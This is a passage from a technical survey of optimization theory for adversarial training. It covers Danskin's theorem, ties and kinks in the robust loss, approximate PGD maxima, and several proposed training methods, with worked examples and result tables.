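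1. Produce M adversarial perturbations for every example. In that paper's version for text, these come from PGD runs with M different starting points.
2. For each m from 1 to M, perturb every example with its m-th perturbation and compute the weight gradient of the average loss. This gives M gradient vectors for the batch.
3. Find the non-negative coefficients, summing to 1, that make the combination of these M vectors as short as possible.
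4. Scale the resulting vector to length 1 and take the optimizer's step against it.

With M = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training with a normalized step. Compute grows in proportion to M, since each update needs M attacks and M weight gradients. The M gradients are also only a sample. If each of K examples has M tied perturbations, the batch loss has M^K tied combinations, because any worst perturbation of one example can occur with any of another's. A direction computed from M of these combinations lowers the loss for those M, but the loss may still rise for the others. A theorem by Latorre and colleagues gives conditions under which the finite set yields the true steepest direction.

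They tested DDi against training with PGD on a synthetic problem with two weights and on CIFAR-10. Networks with smooth activation functions and no BatchNorm (a layer that rescales activations by the mean and variance of the current batch) became robust faster early in training with DDi, and training was more stable. The theory covers this setting. ReLU units violate its differentiability condition, and BatchNorm makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of all the others in the batch, so the inner problem no longer separates by example.

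Most networks trained for robustness use ReLU and BatchNorm, and for these the result was the opposite. Latorre and colleagues acknowledged that PGD training still performs better there and that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher, the senior member of the group, conceded in his 2023 lecture that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter". His later seminar, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, also presents an ablation that adds BatchNorm, ReLU and momentum back to the covered setting. Momentum makes the optimizer follow a running average of past gradients, so its step differs from the one DDi computes.

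A test on text classifiers is another reason to be cautious about DDi's gains. *Extreme Miscalibration* fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative and attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words in the review.

| Training method | Accuracy under TextFooler | Mean confidence on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 97.1% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 97.6% |
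| DDi | 56.5% | 99.97% |
| Ordinary, gradient scaled to length 1 | 47.2% | 99.96% |
| PGD, gradient scaled to length 1 | 58.0% | 99.96% |

DDi looks three times as robust as ordinary training, but most of the gain comes from scaling the gradient to length 1, and PGD training with that change does slightly better than DDi. Without step 4's normalization, DDi's mean confidence dropped to 97.0%, the level of ordinary training. The apparent robustness came from overconfidence: when a model assigns nearly 100% probability to its answer, changing a word barely changes its output, so the attack can't identify which changes are promising. Recalibrating the confidence removed most of the gain. A plausible mechanism is that cross-entropy gradients normally shrink as a model becomes confident, which slows training, whereas steps of fixed length keep increasing the confidence.

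The experiments covered only text, so they don't prove that DDi's gains on CIFAR-10 have the same cause. They do mean that DDi and PGD must be compared under the same normalization before any gain can be attributed to the choice of direction.

### Are ties rare enough to ignore?

The usual defence of the corollary is that exact ties hardly ever occur. Rademacher's theorem supports this. The robust loss φ is locally Lipschitz, so it is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen weights hit with probability zero. Where φ is differentiable, its gradient is the weight gradient at every maximizer, so the corollary holds. Mądry and colleagues made a similar argument for the kinks inside the network, but not for ties.

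A step in a descent direction is guaranteed to lower the loss only if it is small enough, and near a tie it may have to be very small. At θ = 1.99 the one-weight model has a single worst perturbation, −0.1, and an ordinary gradient, −0.376. A step with learning rate 0.1 moves θ across the kink to 2.028 and raises the robust loss from 0.0437 to 0.0531. The next table gives the learning rate above which one step from θ raises the loss.

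| θ | Robust loss | Gradient | Learning rate above which the step raises the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.0841 | −0.522 | 0.348 |
| 1.99 | 0.0437 | −0.376 | 0.048 |
| 1.999 | 0.0404 | −0.362 | 0.0050 |

Each time θ gets ten times closer to the tie, the safe learning rate falls by roughly a factor of ten, but the gradient hardly changes, so you can't tell from it that the tie is near. Training also tends to move the weights toward ties, because minimizing a maximum pushes down whichever loss is largest until another one matches it. So the fact that ties have measure zero doesn't mean that trained weights will be far from them.

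Networks seem to have many near-ties. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The perturbations were about as far apart as two random points of S, at angles close to 90°, and the loss dipped on the straight line between them. Cevher's seminar slides show the same pattern, with distances between optimized perturbations bounded away from zero and losses concentrated well above the clean loss.

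Whether such near-ties do any damage depends on the weight gradients, but these measurements compare only the perturbations and their losses. Two very different perturbations may have nearly the same weight gradient, in which case a step against one gradient lowers both losses. The corollary fails seriously only when the gradients conflict, as (1, 0) and (−2, 1) do. Averaging over a batch also offers some protection, because if one example in 128 is at a tie, its conflicting gradient has a weight of 1/128 in the total. Averaging helps less if most of the examples are near ties of their own.

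### How training can succeed without descent

The example with perturbations A and B also suggests why ordinary adversarial training gets away with using one perturbation at a time. Start at the origin, always step against the gradient of the currently worst perturbation with learning rate 0.1, and choose A when the two tie. The robust loss then goes

1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9

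Three of the ten steps raise the loss. But seven of the ten steps are against A and three against B, matching the proportions 0.7 and 0.3 in the shortest vector, and the weights end at (−0.1, −0.3), where ten steps along −(0.1, 0.3) would have put them. A step against A lowers the loss under A relative to the loss under B by 0.3, and a step against B reverses this by 0.7, so training must take seven steps against A for every three against B to stay near the tie. Stepping against whichever perturbation is currently worst therefore moves the weights, on average, in the direction that DDi computes explicitly.

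Something like this may be happening in deep networks. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked training examples fell steadily, and on CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply whenever they reduced the learning rate. Weights bouncing between the walls of a valley in the loss would produce this pattern, but so does ordinary training on noisy batches.

For a robust loss that is convex in the weights there is a proof that single-perturbation steps succeed. It follows the distance to a minimizer θ* instead of the loss. If g is the weight gradient at any one maximizer and the step is θ′ = θ − ηg, then

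‖θ′ − θ*‖² = ‖θ − θ*‖² − 2η⟨g, θ − θ*⟩ + η²‖g‖²

By convexity, g is a subgradient of φ, so ⟨g, θ − θ*⟩ is at least φ(θ) − φ(θ*), the amount by which the current loss exceeds the minimum. The squared distance to θ* therefore shrinks whenever η is less than 2(φ(θ) − φ(θ*))/‖g‖². This holds even at a tie, and even if the step raises the loss.

A single step can raise the robust loss and still bring the weights closer to a minimizer. If the attacker also has a third perturbation whose loss is 0 at every θ, the robust loss cannot go below zero, and the minimizer closest to the origin is (−1, −3). The step against A from the origin to (−0.1, 0) raises the robust loss from 1 to 1.2 but reduces the squared distance to (−1, −3) from 10 to 9.81. Repeating the ten-step pattern brings the weights to (−1, −3) after 100 steps.

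Adding up the inequality over T steps bounds the average excess loss along the way:

average of φ(θₜ) − φ(θ*) ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

Here R is the initial distance to θ* and G is an upper bound on the length of the gradients. Since φ is convex, the average of the weights over the run satisfies the same bound. With a fixed learning rate, the first term goes to zero as T grows and the second remains, which corresponds to the bouncing around θ = 2 in the one-weight model. Setting η = R/(G√T) makes the bound RG/√T, so longer runs with smaller steps can get arbitrarily close to the minimum.

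Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, examined what happens when the learning rate is constant and as large as one likes. Their model is logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes y = ±1, under an ℓ∞ budget. The attacker's best move has a closed form, and the robust loss is the sum over examples of

ln(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩ + ε‖θ‖₁))

Ties occur here whenever some weight θⱼ is zero, because changing pixel j then has no effect on the loss, though it does affect the weight gradient. Feng and Paudice resolve the tie as PyTorch does, by setting the derivative of |θⱼ| to zero, which is equivalent to leaving pixel j unperturbed. This choice gives the shortest subgradient of ‖θ‖₁, but that need not give the shortest subgradient of the whole loss, so their steps are not guaranteed to reduce the loss.

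If some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed perturbation, then gradient descent with any constant learning rate, starting from zero weights, drives the robust loss to zero at a rate of about 1/t, up to logarithmic factors, where t is the number of steps. The direction of the weight vector converges to the one with the largest margin on attacked inputs. An earlier result of this kind required learning rates exponentially small in the number of input coordinates.

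The proof uses the same distance argument with one change. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so there is no minimizer to measure the distance from. Feng and Paudice instead use a comparison point that moves outward along the largest-margin direction. A constant learning rate doesn't leave the residual error ηG²/2 here because the gradients shrink along with the loss.

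The second theorem shows that for every budget ε > 0 and every number of steps T, there is a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a positive constant that depends only on ε, and on which the loss increases at infinitely many steps. This is consistent with the 1/t rate because the constant in that rate depends on the dataset. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, large steps make the loss oscillate only up to a certain time, after which it falls at every step, and allowing the early oscillation gives a faster rate of 1/T². In adversarial training, both the final monotone phase and the speed-up can disappear.

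## Kinks in the network and kinks in the robust loss

The robust loss of a neural network can have kinks for two reasons. First, the network itself may have kinks. A ReLU unit has one where its input is zero, and a max-pooling unit, which outputs the largest of several inputs, has one where the two largest are equal. These kinks violate the assumption in Danskin's theorem that the loss is differentiable in the weights. Second, the maximization over perturbations can create kinks even when the model is smooth, as it does at θ = 2 in the one-weight model.

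### The measure-zero argument

Mądry and colleagues dismissed the network's kinks in one sentence of their appendix, arguing that training will never encounter them because they have measure zero. Rademacher's theorem supports the premise, as it does for ties. The conclusion is less secure, because the weights and perturbations in training are not picked at random.

Even random weights can put individual units exactly on their kinks. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, built networks of equally wide ReLU layers without biases, drew the weights uniformly between −1 and 1, and found that for some architectures the probability that some unit receives an input of exactly zero was clearly positive. Each unit receives a negative input with probability 1/2, so a whole layer of width p outputs only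 zeros with probability 2⁻ᵖ, and every later unit then computes ReLU(0). This happens in about 92% of networks with width 2 and ten layers, and in about 9% with width 10 and a hundred layers. Backpropagation still returns the correct gradient here, which is zero, because the output is constant near such weights. But the ordinary chain rule does not justify backpropagation even where the loss is differentiable, because units inside the network may not be differentiable there.

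Rounding makes exact zeros more common than they would be with real numbers. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, varied the value that the software uses for ReLU's derivative at zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this changed the output of backpropagation considerably about half of the time. A value of 0 seemed to work best with plain gradient descent, while BatchNorm and the Adam optimizer reduced the effect of the choice.

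Optimization also moves towards kinks. For example, descent on |θ| moves θ towards the minimum, the only point where the function isn't smooth. The attack maximizes over δ, so it moves towards peaks, including peaks shaped like Λ. For a ReLU classifier with fixed weights, cross-entropy loss and an ℓ∞ budget, S can be divided into regions in which every ReLU unit stays on one side of its kink. Within a region the class scores are linear in δ, so the loss is convex in δ and reaches its maximum over the region at a corner. Some worst perturbation therefore either changes every pixel by the full ε or puts at least one unit exactly on its kink.

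### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

Automatic differentiation, such as backpropagation, works on a program rather than on the function the program computes. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, demonstrated this in TensorFlow, which gives relu(t) = max(0, t) the derivative 0 at t = 0. The expression relu(−t) + t computes the same function, but its computed derivative at zero is 1. The average of the two expressions gives 1/2. Their difference is zero for every t, but its computed derivative at t = 0 is 1, so subtracting it from t gives a program that computes t with a computed derivative of 0 there. Gradient descent started at that point would stop, although the function's true slope is 1 everywhere.

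Bolte and Pauwels proved that mini-batch gradient descent from random starting weights avoids such artificial critical points with probability one. Their theorem covers ordinary training, where no attack chooses the input. An attack can make the problem much worse, as a small variation on an example by Pauwels (2021), in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*, shows. Let the attacker choose δ between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

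F(θ, δ) = θ/2 − |θ − δ|

For θ strictly between −1 and 1, the only worst perturbation is δ* = θ, and φ(θ) = θ/2, which is smooth with slope 1/2. Adversarial training holds δ* fixed and differentiates F in θ. With δ* fixed, F has a peak at θ = δ*, with slope 3/2 on the left and −1/2 on the right. If the program computes |t| as 2·relu(−t) + t, automatic differentiation gives |t| a derivative of 1 at zero, so the weight gradient is −1/2. A gradient descent step with learning rate η then increases θ by η/2 and the robust loss by η/4.

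In this example the attack is exact, the maximizer δ* is unique, and the robust loss has no kink, but every small step increases the robust loss. The kinks of F lie on the line δ = θ, which has measure zero in the plane, but the attack returns a point on that line for every θ.

Training omits the second term of the chain rule, the input gradient times the rate at which δ* changes with θ. This term is guaranteed to be zero at an interior maximum only if the loss is smooth. Here automatic differentiation returns an input gradient of 1, and δ* moves at the same rate as θ, so the omitted term is 1. Adding it to the −1/2 that training uses gives the true slope, 1/2.

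### Danskin's theorem with the Clarke subdifferential

A function has no gradient at a kink, but it has gradients at nearby points. The Clarke subdifferential ∂φ(θ) of a locally Lipschitz function φ consists of all limits of its gradients along sequences of differentiable points converging to θ, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero the limits are 0 and 1, so the Clarke subdifferential is the interval from 0 to 1. For a convex function, the Clarke subdifferential equals the ordinary subdifferential, so in the one-weight model at θ = 2 it is again the interval from −0.36 to 0.44. The Clarke subdifferential also exists at points with no subgradient. For example, no linear function touches −|θ| from below at θ = 0, but the Clarke subdifferential there is the interval from −1 to 1.

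Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, state a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are not differentiable in θ. They assume the following:

- S is compact, and F is jointly upper semicontinuous, which means that limits of its values at nearby points never exceed its value at the point itself.
- F is locally Lipschitz in θ, with one constant that works for every δ in S.
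- F has a directional derivative in θ along every direction, for every δ.
- F is Clarke regular in θ.
- The Clarke subdifferential ∂θF(θ, δ) is upper semicontinuous in θ and δ together: when they move a little, the set may suddenly shrink, but it cannot suddenly grow.

Under these conditions, ∂φ(θ) is the convex hull of all the sets ∂θF(θ, δ) with δ in S*(θ).

ReLU networks violate Clarke regularity, which requires the ordinary directional derivative at θ to equal the largest rate of change, in the same direction, that occurs arbitrarily close to θ. The function |θ|, which has a V-shaped kink at zero, meets this condition there because it rises at rate 1 in both directions. The function −|θ| has a Λ-shaped kink and does not meet it, because it falls at rate 1 as θ moves right from zero but rises at rate 1 just to the left of zero. A ReLU network has Λ-shaped kinks wherever raising a unit's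 output lowers the loss, so this version of the theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU classifiers. In the example above, the convex hull is the interval from −1/2 to 3/2, though φ has the single slope 1/2.

### The conservative version

Pauwels starts from a different formula, which uses the Clarke subdifferential of F in θ and δ together. From its elements, which are pairs of a weight part and an input part, he keeps only those whose input part is zero:

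D(θ) = convex hull of { u : (u, 0) in ∂F(θ, δ), δ in S*(θ) }

In the example, the joint subdifferential at δ = θ contains the pairs (1/2 − s, s) for s between −1 and 1. The input part is zero only when s = 0, which gives u = 1/2, the correct slope.

D(θ) can still contain vectors outside the Clarke subdifferential of φ, but Pauwels proved that it is a conservative gradient, a notion he and Bolte introduced in 2019. A conservative gradient assigns a set of vectors to each θ. If the weights move along any path and we pick any vector from the set at each point, the integral of the rates of change these vectors give must equal the change in the function. The vectors can therefore be wrong only on a set of measure zero. Bolte and Pauwels showed that backpropagation returns elements of a conservative gradient for the program it differentiates. In the example, the weight gradient with δ* held fixed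 violates the integral condition. From θ = 0 to θ = 0.5 it is −1/2, which would mean that φ falls by 0.25, but φ rises by 0.25.

Pauwels requires F to be locally Lipschitz and its maximizers to exist and stay within a bounded region when θ varies a little. The loss must also be definable, a condition that excludes functions with infinitely intricate kinks. Functions whose graphs can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities are definable, including ReLU networks with squared loss. A wider definable class that allows exponentials and logarithms covers cross-entropy. Pauwels lets δ range over all of space, but to model a norm ball S, one can project δ into S and subtract from the loss the distance δ moved, which leaves the worst perturbations unchanged. Without definability the result can fail. Pauwels constructed a Lipschitz function whose maximum over δ is θ itself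 for θ between 0 and 1, but whose formula allows the gradient 0 at each of these points, so descent can get stuck anywhere in that interval.

He also proved convergence for definable losses. If every step uses an exact worst perturbation and a vector u from the formula, the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit, and the weights stay bounded, then the robust loss converges and 0 belongs to D(θ) at every limit point. The theorem gives no convergence rate. It also doesn't cover ordinary adversarial training, because that uses whatever weight gradient backpropagation returns, without checking the input part.

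### How far the weight gradient can jump

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied the kinks that the maximization creates. They first assumed a smooth network whose weight gradient changes by at most Lθθ per unit of movement in the weights and at most Lθx per unit of movement in the input. Then for any two weight vectors,

‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ Lθθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εLθx

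The proof bounds the change in the gradient in two steps. Changing the weights while the perturbation stays fixed changes the gradient by at most the first term. Replacing the worst perturbation for θ₁ with the one for θ₂ then changes it by at most the second term, because two points in a ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart. The second term doesn't shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, so the bound allows the gradient to jump between arbitrarily close weights.

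In the one-weight model, the gradient jumps by 0.8 at θ = 2. The weight gradient there is 4δ(1+δ), which changes at a rate of at most 4.8 with respect to δ within S, so the bound on the jump is 0.96. For a general budget ε, the jump is 8ε. For ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues add two constants that do not depend on ε to the bound, to account for the network's own kinks.

A larger budget ε can also turn a harmless kink into the minimum. Liu and colleagues plot the loss log(1 + e^θx) at x = 1, for which the robust loss is log(1 + e^(θ+ε|θ|)). Its slope at θ = 0 is (1−ε)/2 on the left and (1+ε)/2 on the right. With ε = 0.6 these are 0.2 and 0.8, so descent passes through the kink towards negative θ, where the loss is lower. With ε = 1.2 they are −0.1 and 1.1, and the best model is θ = 0, which ignores its input. They prove that all-zero weights are also optimal for linear classifiers with three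 or more classes when the budget is large enough. This is easy to see once the attacker can erase the input. Any model's loss on a blank input is the log of the number of classes, so its robust loss is at least that, and all-zero weights achieve this value under every attack.

### Experiments and the budget schedule

Liu and colleagues trained LeNet networks on MNIST and ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different budgets ε, using PGD for the inner maximization. During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, and the weights stayed near their starting point. During the last 2,000, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training but grew with ε in adversarial training, as it would if the weights were bouncing across kinks. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in the weights, which measure how sharply the loss curves around the final weights, also increased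 with ε.

One experiment tested whether jumping perturbations cause this sharpness by moving the trained weights a small distance in opposite directions and comparing the two sets of PGD perturbations. Along a random direction, the perturbations were nearly the same and the robust error, the share of images misclassified under attack, did not change. Along the direction of greatest curvature, the perturbations differed much more and the robust error rose sharply. These results fit the explanation that the jumps cause the sharpness, but they don't show how much of the curvature comes from the jumps and how much from the network itself.

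Their remedy is to start with a budget of zero and raise it gradually to the target during training. In the full version, periodic adversarial scheduling, the learning rate and the budget restart twice, and the final classifier combines the three models saved at the ends of the periods. The table shows errors for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a target budget of 8/255, when attacked with a 100-step version of PGD that tunes its own step size.

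| Budget during training | Learning rate | Final classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No restarts | One model | 18.62% | 57.26% |
| Linear increase | No restarts | One model | 18.55% | 55.69% |
| Constant | Two restarts | Three models | 21.00% | 50.29% |
| Linear increase | Two restarts | Three models | 20.26% | 49.73% |

The restarts and the combination of three models lower the robust error by about seven points even with a constant budget. A gradual increase in the budget lowers the error by 1.6 points without these two techniques and by 0.6 points with them. Liu and colleagues describe the method as free of computational overhead, which is true of training, but each prediction needs three networks. The gradual increase helped more on MNIST at ε = 0.4, where it also made training work over a wider range of learning rates.

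### Consequences for optimization and generalization

Sharpness can grow with the budget ε even where the robust loss is smooth. For logistic regression, Liu and colleagues fix the dual norm of the weight vector at 1, so the loss on each example is log(1 + e^(ε−m)), where m is the margin by which the model classifies it correctly. The function log(1 + eᵘ) curves most at u = 0. When every margin exceeds ε, a larger budget moves ε − m closer to 0 for every example, so the curvature increases in every direction. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for this model.

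Kinks and sharpness don't always prevent gradient descent from converging. It still converges in the logistic regression setting of Feng and Paudice, where the robust loss has kinks. There is no comparable guarantee for deep networks trained at a constant learning rate.

The jumps may also hurt generalization, the performance on new data. Consider two training runs whose datasets differ in a single example. With a smooth loss, runs with almost equal weights compute almost equal gradients on a shared batch, so they drift apart slowly. With the robust loss, each step can add up to 2ηεLθx to the distance between their weights, however close they were, and over T steps these additions can reach 2ηεLθxT. If the final weights depend that strongly on one example, training performance is a less reliable guide to performance on new images. This total is only an upper bound, but it grows with the budget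 and the length of training, and adversarial training does have a much larger gap between training and test performance than ordinary training.

Sharpness itself is a weaker explanation of that gap. Liu and colleagues note that sharp minima often generalize worse than flat ones, but that the link is disputed because rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make a minimum sharper without changing the function the network computes.

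## When the attack finds only an approximate maximum

Danskin's theorem takes the weight gradient at the worst perturbation in S. PGD climbs the loss for a few steps and returns the point it has reached, which may not be the worst one. Call that perturbation δ̃. Its shortfall γ is the amount by which its loss misses the maximum:

γ = φ(θ) − F(θ, δ̃)

Each training step uses the weight gradient at the approximate maximizer δ̃ as if it were the gradient of φ(θ), the maximum of L(θ, x+δ, y) over allowed perturbations δ. This gradient can be inaccurate even when the loss at δ̃ is close to the maximum, because two perturbations with almost equal losses can have very different weight gradients. A small gap between the two losses does help if the loss is convex in the weights or strongly concave in the perturbation.

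### A loss that is convex in the weights

Suppose that F is convex in θ for every fixed δ, and let g = ∇θF(θ, δ̃). Then for any other weights θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ F(θ′, δ̃) ≥ F(θ, δ̃) + ⟨g, θ′ − θ⟩ = φ(θ) − γ + ⟨g, θ′ − θ⟩

So the linear function with slope g and value φ(θ) − γ at θ never exceeds φ. Such a g is a γ-subgradient of φ. Textbooks usually write ε-subgradient, but ε is the budget here. With γ = 0, g is an ordinary subgradient.

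With an exact attack, a small enough step always brings the weights closer to a minimizer θ*. The same calculation works here with γ subtracted:

⟨g, θ − θ*⟩ ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ*) − γ

A small step therefore still reduces the distance to θ* as long as the excess loss, φ(θ) − φ(θ*), is greater than γ. Over T steps with learning rate η, initial distance R and gradients no longer than G,

average of φ(θₜ) − φ(θ*) ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + average of γₜ

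The attack's shortfalls from the true maximum enter the bound as an average, so they do not accumulate over a long run. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, prove such a bound for an attack penalized for large perturbations. They expect it to hold near local minima of non-convex losses too, but don't prove this.

An example by Liang and colleagues shows that the shortfall term can't be improved. Their model is a single ReLU unit with clean input 0, target 0 and squared loss, and the attacker may choose any δ between −1 and 1:

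F(θ, δ) = max(θδ, 0)²

At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, where the loss is 1 and the weight gradient is 2. But the input gradient is zero at δ = 0, so an attack that starts at the clean input never moves. The weight gradient is also zero there, so training stops at θ = 1, although the best weight is 0. The loss is convex in θ and the guarantee holds, but it doesn't ensure any progress here because the attack's loss is 1 below the maximum and the excess loss is also 1. Starting the attack at a uniformly random δ fails half the time, because the input gradient is zero at every δ ≤ 0. Five independent random starts all fail with probability 1/32.

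### A loss that is strongly concave in the perturbation

A function is μ-strongly concave if it curves downward in every direction at least as sharply as −(μ/2)‖δ‖². On a convex set S such a function has exactly one maximizer δ*. Strong concavity gives

F(θ, δ̃) ≤ F(θ, δ*) + ⟨∇δF(θ, δ*), δ̃ − δ*⟩ − (μ/2)‖δ̃ − δ*‖²

The inner product is at most zero, because otherwise the attacker could raise the loss by moving from δ* towards δ̃. Hence γ ≥ (μ/2)‖δ̃ − δ*‖², which means that δ̃ lies within √(2γ/μ) of δ*. If the weight gradient changes by at most Lθx per unit of movement in the input, then

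‖∇θF(θ, δ̃) − ∇φ(θ)‖ ≤ Lθx √(2γ/μ)

This guarantee is stronger than the first because it bounds the error of the gradient itself. When the bound is smaller than the length of ∇φ(θ), the step is certain to be in a descent direction. But halving the bound requires cutting the attack's shortfall to a quarter.

### Why deep networks get neither guarantee

The one-weight model violates the second assumption because its loss, (θ(1+δ) − 2)², is convex in δ. At θ = 1.95, the loss is zero at δ = 0.0256 and rises on both sides. A local search that starts below 0.0256 ends at the true maximizer, δ = −0.1, but one that starts above it ends at δ = +0.1. If the starting points are uniformly random, 37% of searches end at +0.1. The robust loss at θ = 1.95 is 0.0600, and the table shows the result of one step with learning rate 0.1.

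| Attack returns | Loss found | Weight gradient | θ after the step | Robust loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = −0.1 | 0.0600 | −0.441 | 1.994 | 0.0422 |
| δ = +0.1 | 0.0210 | +0.319 | 1.918 | 0.0749 |

The wrong local maximum reverses the sign of the gradient, and the step raises the robust loss by a quarter. The first guarantee, which applies because the loss is convex in θ, allows this step away from the minimum because the shortfall of 0.039 exceeds the excess loss of 0.020. Training with an attack that always started at +0.1 would eventually lower the weight to 1.818, where the attack would find a loss of zero but the robust loss would be 0.132, more than three times its minimum.

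A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the first guarantee does not apply. The second does not apply either, because the loss is not strongly concave in δ. With cross-entropy, a ReLU classifier's loss is convex in δ within each region where no unit switches on or off. Mądry and colleagues also found that the loss dips between the endpoints of different PGD runs, whereas a strongly concave function would be higher between two points of equal value.

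### Treating a local maximum as a global one

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD finds only local maxima, but argued that a local maximum δ̃ is the global maximum on some smaller set S′ inside S. Danskin's theorem then applies to S′, so the gradient at δ̃ gives a descent direction for the robust loss of an attacker confined to S′.

In the one-weight model at θ = 1.95, S′ can be the interval from 0 to 0.1, where δ = +0.1 is the worst choice. The step against the derivative 0.319 lowers the largest loss on this interval from 0.0210 to 0.0121, but raises the largest loss on the whole of S from 0.0600 to 0.0749. The argument therefore shows that the step makes progress against the attack PGD found, but not necessarily against the worst attack.

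The argument also applies to training that does not produce robust networks. Any perturbation, including δ = 0, is the global maximum of the set that contains only that perturbation. Ordinary training on clean images therefore makes progress against an attacker confined to S′ = {0}, but almost any real attack can fool the resulting networks. S′ also changes with each attack, so each training step lowers a different function, and the sequence of steps need not lower any single function.

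If δ̃ fools the network, a small gradient step on the weights still lowers the loss at δ̃ itself, as Mądry and colleagues also argue. Whether the step helps against other perturbations depends on how similar their weight gradients are to the one at δ̃, and on whether PGD misses much worse perturbations.

### How close PGD comes to the maximum

The PGD restarts of Mądry and colleagues are relevant to the second condition. The final losses clustered for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. If those losses are close to the true maximum, the shortfall γ is small.

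Restarts can't establish that an attack has come close to the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, and argued that any attack using only gradients would struggle to find them. Their results also show that a longer gradient search finds more successful perturbations. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, their MNIST network correctly classified 93.2% of test digits under one 40-step PGD run and 89.3% under twenty 100-step runs. So for roughly one digit in 25, the single run missed a successful perturbation that the longer search found. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 50.0% under PGD-7, the attack used in training, to 45.8% under PGD-20.

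Stopping early is a problem for stronger attacks too. Liang and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's components for longer than usual on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a 100-class set of larger photographs. The number of steps an attack needed to find its best perturbation varied greatly between images, and AutoAttack's default step limit usually ended the search too soon. Even the longer limits of 500 and 1,000 steps were sometimes too short. The researchers recommend a solver that reports how close it is to a stationary point, so the user can decide whether to continue.

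### Making the inner problem concave

Another response is to change the attacker's problem until a local search can solve it. Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi did this in 2018 with a transport penalty, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe. The attacker may replace the whole data distribution with another one, but pays λ times the squared Wasserstein distance between them. That distance measures how far, at the least, the data must travel to turn one distribution into the other. By a duality result, the problem separates into one problem per example:

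max over δ of L(θ, x+δ, y) − λ‖δ‖²

The penalty replaces the budget ε. If the input gradient changes by at most Lxx per unit of input change, the loss curves upward at a rate of at most Lxx. The penalty curves downward at rate 2λ, so for λ > Lxx/2 the penalized loss is strongly concave with μ = 2λ − Lxx. It then has a single maximizer, which gradient ascent finds from any starting point, and Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of the penalized robust loss.

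In the one-weight model the penalized loss is concave in δ when λ > θ². With λ = 5 and θ = 1.95, every search ends at δ* = −0.081, where the weight gradient is −0.384 and has the right sign. Solving for the maximum at any θ with θ² < 5 gives

λ(θ − 2)²/(λ − θ²)

This function is smooth at θ = 2, so the penalty has removed the kink. But at θ = 2 the penalized attacker also does best by leaving the input unchanged. The penalized loss there is zero, although an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could still cause a loss of 0.04.

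The same trade-off applies in general. At the maximizer the input gradient equals 2λδ*, so the perturbation's length is the gradient's length divided by 2λ, and a larger λ gives a smaller perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues argue that the condition on λ is impractical for neural networks. Computing exactly how fast a network's output can change is already NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist, and the upper bounds that can be computed are loose, reaching the order of 10⁶ for standard image networks. A λ large enough to guarantee concavity makes the perturbations so small that the method approaches ordinary training.

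They therefore keep λ small, accept a non-concave problem and improve the search. Their two-dimensional example has a loss with two peaks and two training points. Gradient ascent moves each point to the peak that would have been better for the other point. Swapping the two endpoints leaves the total loss unchanged but reduces the total squared distance travelled from about 36.6 to 28.0, so the original endpoints were not the attacker's best choice.

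Their algorithm, multi-start particle ascent, uses this observation on a batch of examples:

1. Run gradient ascent for every example in the batch.
2. Put all the endpoints into a common pool.
3. Let each example take the endpoint from the pool that maximizes its own penalized loss.
4. Repeat from these new positions, and finish with a last reassignment.

They prove that if the data distribution has positive density everywhere, the result approaches the global maximum as the batch grows, for any λ > 0. A second method trains a neural network to produce the perturbations and restricts its form to prevent such wasteful crossings. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows.

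| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 s |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
| Trained perturbation network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |

The better solvers gain four to seven points over PGD training but take five to six times as long. The gain may not come from better inner maximization. Two training photographs usually lie much farther apart than 0.5, so an endpoint found for one should rarely be a useful perturbation of another.

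### FOSC: measuring whether the attack has converged

The shortfall depends on the unknown maximum, so no one can compute it during training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure that needs only the input gradient at δ̃. They call it the First-Order Stationary Condition, or FOSC:

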